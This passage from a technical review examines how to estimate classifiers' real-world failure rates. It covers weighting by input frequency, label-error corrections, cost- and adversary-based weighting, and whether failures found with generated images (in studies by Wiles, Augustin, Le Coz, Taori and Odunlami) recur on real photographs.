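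The weights in this version appear to count frequency twice. Dong and colleagues assume that the data set is a random sample of use. If it is, common images already have more regions, so every region should have an importance weight of 1. Applying the extra weights to a random sample of the cheque digits would give about 1.05% instead of 1.475%.

A region may also contain inputs with different correct labels. For MNIST, Dong and colleagues let each pixel change by up to 0.3. Tramèr and colleagues managed to change the correct label of 21% of digits within the same limit. Random changes of that size seldom turn one digit into another, so the effect on the estimate is probably small.

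*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies the profile to language models. It groups tasks into domains and subdomains and weights each by its share of use. It starts from a range of prior beliefs, so the result is a range too. It also estimates the chance of completing a given number of future tasks without a failure. If failures are independent, this chance is (1 − R)ⁿ for n tasks, so the cheque reader would have only a 23% chance of reading 100 digits without a mistake.

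*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* reports that GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. A user whose questions were 90% like the first set would see about 87% accuracy, while one with the opposite mixture would see about 59%. The paper notes that the user profiles in its experiments were illustrative, so the results do not show how reliable the model is for any actual group of users.

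Records of actual use already contain each kind of input in the right proportion, but they can lack details needed to assess safety. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that can overrule a self-driving car's planned movement. They show that even an analysis meant to be cautious can be dangerously optimistic if the log records the monitor's failures without distinguishing needless interventions from missed dangers.

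The correct label can also be hard to establish. If the car brakes and no accident follows, that doesn't show that braking was necessary, so someone has to work out what would have happened without it. Salako and Muhammad do not model errors in these labels.

### How label errors interact with weights

A wrong label changes a weighted estimate more when the test has a large weight. In the equal set of 300 cheque digits, one false alarm on a clean scan adds 0.9 percentage points to the estimated deployment rate, while one on a stamped digit adds only 0.001. Checking the few reported failures on clean scans therefore improves the estimate far more than checking those on stamped digits, even though the stamped digits will probably be the hardest to label.

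An average rate of label errors can therefore be misleading. Suppose the test procedure reports every true failure, but also wrongly reports 0.5% of correct outputs on clean scans, 2% on faint digits and 30% on stamped ones. The weighted failure rate is then 2.11% instead of 1.475%. Across the equal set, the procedure wrongly reports 3.9% of correct outputs. If the tester uses this average in the Rogan–Gladen correction, the result is −1.9%. In use, where most digits are clean scans, the procedure would wrongly report only 0.65% of correct outputs, and with this figure the correction gives 1.475%.

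Dobi and colleagues derive the same result for posts. In their version of the formula for the reported rate, the sensitivity and the false-alarm rate are averages that count each post once per view. If risky or popular posts are harder to judge, error rates measured on a conveniently collected set of posts will differ from these averages, and a correction based on them will be wrong. They therefore draw the posts for human checking with the same probabilities and weights as the main sample. They do not report how strongly errors and weights are related at Pinterest, so the size of the problem there is unknown.

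Because violations are rare, false alarms can make up much of the measured share. Dobi and colleagues therefore treat sudden rises in that share as suspect. They have the model relabel the same posts and ask experts to check the flagged posts that most affect the estimate.

Testers who use a search can't fully copy this method because they don't know the sampling probabilities. They can at least measure the false-alarm rate separately for each kind of input, which would have prevented the negative result in the cheque example.

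### When frequency is the wrong weight

The deployment failure rate counts all failures equally, regardless of how much harm each does. If a failure on an input of kind k costs cₖ, the expected cost per input is the sum of pₖλₖcₖ. If misreading a stamped digit costs the bank 100 times as much as misreading any other digit, stamped digits account for 85% of the expected cost, although only about 5% of the failures are on stamped digits.

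Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues distinguish reliability from safety. A system can be reliable but unsafe if its rare failures are catastrophic, or safe but unreliable if it often fails harmlessly. Even expected harm may be a poor way to judge catastrophic failures, since a low enough probability can make any disaster look acceptable on average. A tester may prefer to set a maximum failure rate for inputs on which a failure would be catastrophic, however rare those inputs are.

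Frequency is also the wrong weight when an adversary chooses the input. A forger who learns that the program misreads 80% of stamped digits can stamp every cheque, so it no longer matters that only 0.1% of ordinary digits are stamped. The bank then needs to know the highest failure rate among the inputs a forger could produce. This requires a threat model, which is an explicit description of what the attacker can do.

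If the forger can also test digits on a copy of the program, the relevant figure may be higher than 80%, because the forger will submit only the digits that work. The share of seeds from which a search finds a true failure can then be a better guide than the deployment rate, provided the search makes only changes the forger could make.

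## Whether failures on generated inputs recur on real ones

A classifier that mistakes a fly on a flower for a bee in a generated picture might not make the same mistake with a photograph. Testers can find out by collecting photographs of flies on flowers. The failure may recur in these photographs even if the classifier's overall score on generated tests poorly predicts its score on real data.

### From a misclassified image to a description

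To look for real examples of a failure, a tester first needs a description of it. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, produced such descriptions automatically. They tested ResNet-50, a widely used ImageNet classifier, with the help of Imagen, which generates images from text, and Flamingo, which describes images in words. Their method has five steps:

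1. Imagen generates images from a plain prompt that names the class, such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)". The share that the classifier gets wrong is the baseline failure rate.
2. A program groups the misclassified images by the classifier's output and by how similar they look.
3. Flamingo describes the images in each group in a few short sentences.
4. Imagen generates new images from each description, and the researchers check whether the failure rate is above the baseline.
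5. They try each sentence separately and drop adjectives, looking for a shorter description with a similar failure rate.

For flies, one description mentioned a blurred background, a fly in focus, a yellow flower and a green background. The sentence "it is on a flower" was enough to raise the failure rate.

Wiles and colleagues picked three classes at random and chose one wrong label for each by hand. They counted an output as a failure only if the classifier's top three labels included neither the correct class nor a closely related one. They generated images for each prompt until 20 had received the chosen wrong label, which took 9.1 million images for plain Persian cats.

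| Prompt | All failures | Chosen wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Persian cat | 0.11% | snow leopard, 0.00022% |
| Persian cat, green background | 0.64% | snow leopard, 0.0032% |
| Fly | 0.48% | bee, 0.0014% |
| Fly on a flower | 4.11% | bee, 0.72% |
| Crayfish | 0.93% | chainlink fence, 0.00047% |
| Crayfish in a net | 6.31% | chainlink fence, 1.73% |

Adding the net made the mistaken label "chainlink fence" about 3,700 times as common, but that ratio is so large mainly because the mistake almost never happened without a net. Even with the net, fewer than 2% of the images got that label.

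Choosing the worst of many descriptions tends to exaggerate the failure rates of the ones chosen. Wiles and colleagues therefore repeated the fly and crayfish experiments ten times, with a slightly different counting rule. The average failure rates were 0.58% for flies on flowers and 2.09% for crayfish in nets. These are close to the original figures, so luck does not explain the two results.

The automatic search can still miss a more informative description of the failures. Wiles and colleagues found that Persian cats walking in snow were misclassified as snow leopards five times as often as cats against a green background, and that the total failure rate rose to 8.15%. Imagen seldom generates a cat in snow unless the prompt asks for it, so the search has few such failures to describe.

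### Other generators and real photographs

A failure could come from something peculiar to Imagen's pictures. To test this, Wiles and colleagues used two other programs, DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion, to generate 30 images for each fly and crayfish prompt. With DALL·E 2, adding the flower raised the number of flies labelled "bee" from none to nine, and adding the net raised the number of crayfish labelled "chainlink fence" from none to four. With Stable Diffusion, adding the net raised the crayfish failures from four to 16, but adding the flower raised the fly failures only from one to two, too small a difference to be evidence of an effect.

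They then searched Google for 30 photographs each of "fly", "fly on flower", "crayfish" and "crayfish in net", all of which had to show the animal. The classifier labelled two of the flies on flowers "bee" and four of the crayfish in nets "chainlink fence", but made neither error on the other photographs of the same animals. If the flower and net made no difference, both "bee" errors would fall among the flower photographs about a quarter of the time, and all four "chainlink fence" errors would fall among the net photographs about 6% of the time. The photographs therefore support the crayfish result better than the fly result, although neither is strong evidence by itself.

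The photographs also provide a check on the labels, because Imagen sometimes draws the wrong thing. Wiles and colleagues found that, of 2,000 generated images covering 200 classes, 3.95% did not show the requested class and 1.45% showed something from an unrelated group. Both averages are higher than the failure rates of all three plain prompts, so some of the reported failures may be false alarms. Photographs that people have confirmed to show a fly avoid this problem.

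In a larger check, Wiles and colleagues used their method to find 36 more pairs of correct and wrong labels. They searched Google with each prompt, downloaded the first 100 images, and tested five versions of ResNet-50 on them. The wrong label appeared for only six of the 36 pairs, and for those six it was more common with the description than without it. The table compares the rates for four of the six.

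| Description | Wrong label | Generated: plain → described | Real: plain → described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin, flying | hummingbird | 0.0032% → 7.35% | 1.10% → 10.31% |
| Orange and white chameleon with a stick | agama, another lizard | 0.15% → 1.01% | 1.70% → 4.35% |
| Lighthouse on a small island at the horizon | submarine | 0.041% → 12.5% | 0.38% → 2.68% |
| Lighter with a flame | candle | 5.37% → 41.67% | 0.65% → 2.63% |

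The effect has the same direction in all four rows, but its size varies. Flying made the robin error about 2,300 times as common in generated images and nine times as common in photographs. The relative effect of a flame was more similar in the two kinds of image, but lighters with or without a flame were misclassified as candles far more often in generated images.

For the other 30 pairs, none of the photographs received the wrong label, with or without the description. Wiles and colleagues suggest that 100 images were too few. This is plausible for the many pairs that failed on about 1% of generated images, since at that rate there is a 37% chance of seeing no failures in 100 images. But six of the 30 pairs had failure rates of 12.5% or more on generated images, and even at 12.5%, the chance of no failures in 100 independent images is less than one in 500,000. In two of these six pairs,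 generated white envelopes with a red dot were labelled as ping-pong balls 75% of the time, and generated fluffy white feather boas were labelled as Maltese dogs 42% of the time.

Something other than sample size must explain the result for these six pairs. The downloaded photographs may not have matched the descriptions, the five classifiers may not have shared the original classifier's fault, or the fault may occur mainly in generated images. Looking at the photographs would test the first explanation, and running the original classifier on them would test the second.

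### DiG-IN's search for real examples

In *DiG-IN*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023) compared two classifiers on generated images, then looked for real examples of the failures they found. Their program adjusts the inputs to Stable Diffusion until one classifier is confident that the image shows a chosen class and the other is not. The classifiers were CLIP, which scored each image against the names of ImageNet's classes, and ConvNeXt-B, which had learned the classes from ImageNet's labelled photographs.

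The generated images showed that CLIP relied too much on individual words in the class names. It labelled stone arch bridges "steel arch bridge", spoons on wooden tables "wooden spoon", waffles "waffle iron", and pictures containing a bar and outer space "space bar".

Augustin and colleagues then searched LAION-5B, a dataset of billions of captioned web images, with phrases such as "an image of a spoon on a wooden table". They found many images that confirmed the "steel arch bridge" and "wooden spoon" failures. The result for "waffle iron" was mixed, because ConvNeXt-B gave some real images of waffles the same wrong label with high confidence. For "space bar", they found only a few images that fitted the pattern.

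The search provides examples but not a failure rate, because the number of images examined is not reported. The search tool uses CLIP to match images to text, so it may favour images that CLIP links strongly to the words in the query. This makes examples easier to find but less typical of photographs in general.

Only the bridge is clearly an error on the ImageNet task. ImageNet has a class, "viaduct", for a stone arch bridge, but no class for a metal spoon, a waffle or a bar in outer space. Pictures of those three are invalid inputs under the definition of validity used for generated tests, even when they are real photographs. The failure can still matter if users submit photographs of metal spoons, but then the remedy may be to add a class or let the classifier decline to answer.

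For the bridges, Augustin and colleagues also had labelled photographs from ImageNet's validation set. CLIP classified 14% of the viaducts as "steel arch bridge". This is better evidence than the web search, because nobody chose these photographs to match the suspected failure. Testers can also compare this rate with other classifiers' rates.

### What a failed search shows

A search for real examples can fail because nobody finds a suitable photograph, as largely happened with "space bar". The classifier might still fail on such a photograph. The search therefore suggests that pₖ, the share of deployment inputs of this kind, is low, but it provides little information about λₖ, the failure rate on them.

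The search can also find suitable photographs that the classifier labels correctly. This is evidence that λₖ is low for real inputs, and more photographs make it stronger. If a classifier gets all of 30 randomly chosen photographs right, its failure rate could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence. With 100 photographs, the limit is about 3%. The classifier labelled generated flies on flowers as bees at a rate of 0.72%. If the true rate on photographs were the same, a tester would need about 415 of them to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. At the rate for the cats with a green background, the tester would need more than 90,000.

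These limits apply only to photographs the search engine would return, which are not a random sample of the inputs a deployed classifier receives. The engine may return disproportionately many clear, centred pictures, which are probably easier to classify.

Sometimes a tester finds a real failure but describes it wrongly. *Efficient Exploration of Image Classifier Failures with Bayesian Optimization and Text-to-Image Models* (Le Coz, Ouertatani and colleagues, 2024) describes tests of a dog detector on generated images with 1,032 combinations of viewpoint, colour, time, place and weather. For side views of white dogs on a beach by day, accuracy was 98% in sunshine and 86% in rain. But Le Coz and colleagues note that the image generator tended to add umbrellas when the prompt mentioned rain. If the umbrellas cause the errors, photographs of wet dogs without umbrellas will not reproduce them,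 and a tester may wrongly conclude that the failure was an artefact.

Other combinations in this test barely exist outside generated images. The detector was right about only 66% of images of a blue dog seen from behind on a foggy mountain at night, and an ordinary search won't find enough photographs of this to check the figure. A tester could instead use photographs of brown dogs in the same conditions, which would show whether the viewpoint, fog and darkness are enough to cause errors.

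Testers can also stage the missing photographs themselves. Augustin and colleagues mention an earlier project in which researchers found failures in a 3D simulator and then rebuilt the scenes by hand with real objects. This works for simple scenes, such as a spoon on a table. If the classifier also fails on the staged photograph, the failure is not an artefact of the generator, even if such scenes are rare.

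Wiles and colleagues report no real failures for 30 of their pairs, so the failures on generated images remain unconfirmed for those pairs. They present this lack as evidence that generated images have an advantage, because they are not limited to what a search engine can find. That would be a fair point if suitable photographs were rare, but white feather boas, for example, are not especially hard to photograph.

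### Altered photographs as a guide to new ones

Confirming individual failures does not show whether a better score on generated tests means better performance on real data. The largest early study of a similar question, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020), evaluated 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 test conditions. Its synthetic conditions used altered photographs instead of newly generated scenes, with changes such as noise, blur, artificial fog and small alterations chosen to mislead the classifier. Its natural conditions used unmodified images, such as new photographs of the same classes and neighbouring frames from videos.

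Comparing accuracy alone would be misleading, because a classifier that does better on ordinary ImageNet photographs usually does better everywhere. Taori and colleagues therefore measured what they call effective robustness:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of classifier f on the original test set, and acc₂ is its accuracy on the new one. The function β gives the accuracy expected on the new set from an ordinary classifier with the same acc₁. Suppose ordinary classifiers that score 80% on ImageNet score 69% on the new photographs. A classifier that also scores 80% on ImageNet but scores 71% on the new photographs then has an effective robustness of two percentage points.

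"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" compared classifiers' robustness to synthetic changes with their effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, a new ImageNet test set built by Recht and colleagues. Effective robustness is accuracy beyond what a classifier's accuracy on the original test set predicts. The correlation was 0.24 for noise, blur and similar damage, and −0.05 for changes chosen to mislead the classifier. A developer who made a classifier more robust to these changes could therefore expect little or no extra benefit on the new photographs.

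The correlations are low partly because hardly anything improved effective robustness on ImageNet-V2. Among the more accurate classifiers, the largest gains were about one to two points, from models trained on far more data. When nearly all the values are close to zero, no synthetic score can predict such small differences very well.

The results also varied more than the two averages suggest. Robustness to brightness changes or blur correlated better with robustness to new photographs than other synthetic measures did, although training on such changes did not help much. On a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, one method of training on altered images added 11.2 points of effective robustness. Testers therefore have to find out which real changes a synthetic test is informative about, since it can be informative about some and not others.

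A classifier can have higher effective robustness and still be less accurate. On one set of video frames, classifiers trained to resist small pixel changes had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but their accuracy on the difficult frames was on average 8.5 points lower than that of the same type of network without this training.

Taori and colleagues also tested the classifiers on ImageNet-A, a set of real photographs that other researchers had selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. Classifiers worse than ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs did little better than chance on ImageNet-A. Among better classifiers, each additional percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least eight more on ImageNet-A. Keeping only the images that one classifier gets wrong therefore distorts comparisons between classifiers, even when every image is real.

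In a related experiment, Wiles and colleagues collected thousands of Imagen-generated images that a vision transformer, another type of classifier, had misclassified. They then trained new versions of it on ImageNet photographs, with and without some of these images. Adding the images raised accuracy on held-out generated failures from 5.6% to 88.1%, but accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell slightly, from 82.6% to 82.1%. The added images might still have improved accuracy on real photographs of the same unusual scenes, but ImageNet probably contains too few such photographs to show this.

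### Scores from newer generators

*When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?* (Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk, 2026) compares scores on real images with scores on images from four current generators (FLUX.2, Stable Diffusion 3.5, Qwen-Image and HunyuanImage 3.0). It studies classifiers trained on generated images rather than generated tests of classifiers trained on photographs, so its results apply only indirectly to testing.

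A vision-language model described each of 10,400 ImageNet photographs of four kinds of big cat and four kinds of bear. From these descriptions, the generators produced 32,200 images whose content roughly matched that of the photographs.

A neural network could tell the generated images from the photographs almost perfectly, although many looked photorealistic to people. To find out how badly such a difference could mislead a tester, Odunlami and colleagues then trained a classifier on correctly labelled generated images and deliberately mislabelled photographs. It misclassified at most 0.5% of generated test images but as many as 99.25% of real ones, so no test that used only the generated images would have revealed the problem.

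The researchers acknowledge that ordinary training would almost certainly not produce such a classifier. To see what usually happens, they trained 90 networks of 14 types on generated images alone and measured their error rates on generated and real test images. The two error rates rose and fell together. For images from Qwen-Image, the error rate on generated images accounted for up to 92% of the variation (r²) in the error rate on real ones across the 90 networks.

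Even with an r² of 0.92, synthetic error can rank similar classifiers in the wrong order. If the real error rates of the 90 networks had a standard deviation of ten percentage points, predictions from the synthetic error would typically be off by about three. Such predictions are accurate enough to separate a poor network from a good one, but not to choose between two that differ by one point. Odunlami and colleagues therefore call synthetic error an unreliable proxy for real performance and recommend validating on real data.

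The correlation may also be weaker in ordinary testing. These networks had learned from the same generators that produced their synthetic test images, unlike a classifier trained on photographs. The generated images also followed descriptions of real photographs, whereas a search for failures deliberately moves away from typical images, so its results are less likely to match those on real data.

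Even when the scores correlate, they can differ greatly. ResNet-50 failed on 16% of the Persian cats, 8% of the flies and 18% of the crayfish in ImageNet's test photographs, but on only 0.11%, 0.48% and 0.93% of those in Imagen's pictures from plain prompts. Wiles and colleagues suggest that the generator produces more typical examples, though wrong labels in ImageNet may account for some of the difference. Le Coz and colleagues found the opposite for their dog detector, which was right on more than 99% of ImageNet's validation photographs but on only 66% of the generated blue dogs. Depending on the prompt, a generated test can make a classifier look much better or much worse than it is on real images.

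### Matching test sets on a noisy score

One response to such differences is to select generated images that score about the same as real ones on some measure of quality or similarity. This kind of matching can go wrong even with real photographs, as it did with ImageNet-V2.

When Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet in 2019, they wanted the new photographs to be about as easy to recognise as the old ones. They showed crowd workers images together with a class name and recorded the share of workers who said the class was present, which they called the selection frequency. They then chose new photographs whose selection frequencies matched those of the original test set, but classifiers still did much worse on them.

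Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of this drop to the matching. Each selection frequency came from a limited number of workers, so it was a noisy estimate of how recognisable the image was. The new photographs came from a pool with more unclear images than ImageNet. A high-scoring photograph from that pool was therefore more likely than an ImageNet photograph with the same score to be an unclear one whose score was too high by chance. Correcting for this bias left about 3.6 percentage points (±1.5) of the original 11.7-point drop unexplained.

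Suppose workers recognise the class in a clear image 90% of the time and in an unclear one 60%. In the old pool, 80% of the images are clear, and in the new pool only 30% are. Ten workers judge every image, and the researchers keep those that exactly eight accepted. About 86% of the images kept from the old pool will be clear, but only 41% of those from the new pool. If a classifier also gets 90% of clear images and 60% of unclear ones right, its accuracy will be 86% on the old images and 72% on the new ones, even though the same number of workers accepted each image. If 40 workers judged each image and the researchers kept those that exactly 32 accepted, the gap would shrink from about 14 points to about seven.

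How much bias remains in ImageNet-V2 is hard to determine. Taori and colleagues cite an experiment where people classified photographs from both test sets about equally well, which suggests that the new ones were not much harder for people. But that experiment measured whether people could find the correct class, and a crowd worker may reject an image that only a more careful person would recognise.

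The same problem arises if a tester chooses generated images by their similarity to photographs. Suppose the tester keeps generated palaces whose CLIP scores match those of real palaces. If the generator produces many defective buildings, the ones kept will be worse on average than real palaces with the same scores, and the classifier's lower accuracy on them will partly reflect those defects. If the generator mostly produces very typical palaces, the matched images can instead be easier to classify than the real ones.

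An automatic score also makes the error harder to reduce. Asking more crowd workers averages out some of their mistakes, but recalculating the same CLIP score gives the same number. The tester needs a measure that played no part in the selection. In the example with ten workers, a new group would accept on average 86% of the old images and 72% of the new ones, a difference that the first scores did not show.

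Measures that compare whole sets have a similar weakness. Wiles and colleagues used the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the averages and spreads of features that a trained network extracts from two sets of images, and is lower when the sets are more alike. Two sets of generated failures had distances of 48.3 and 53.9 from ImageNet's test photographs, compared with 56.6 for the real photographs in ImageNet-A. The generated images were closer to ImageNet by this measure, but that does not make them a better guide to failures on real images.

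Odunlami and colleagues prove a more general version of this point. Even if generated and real images are extremely close on average, a sufficiently flexible classifier can be nearly perfect on one set and wrong on almost all of the other. They can rule this out only with further assumptions, including a limit on how abruptly the classifier's output and the true label probabilities can change between similar images. To find out whether a generated test set predicts real performance, a tester therefore has to compare several classifiers' results on it with their results on labelled real images.
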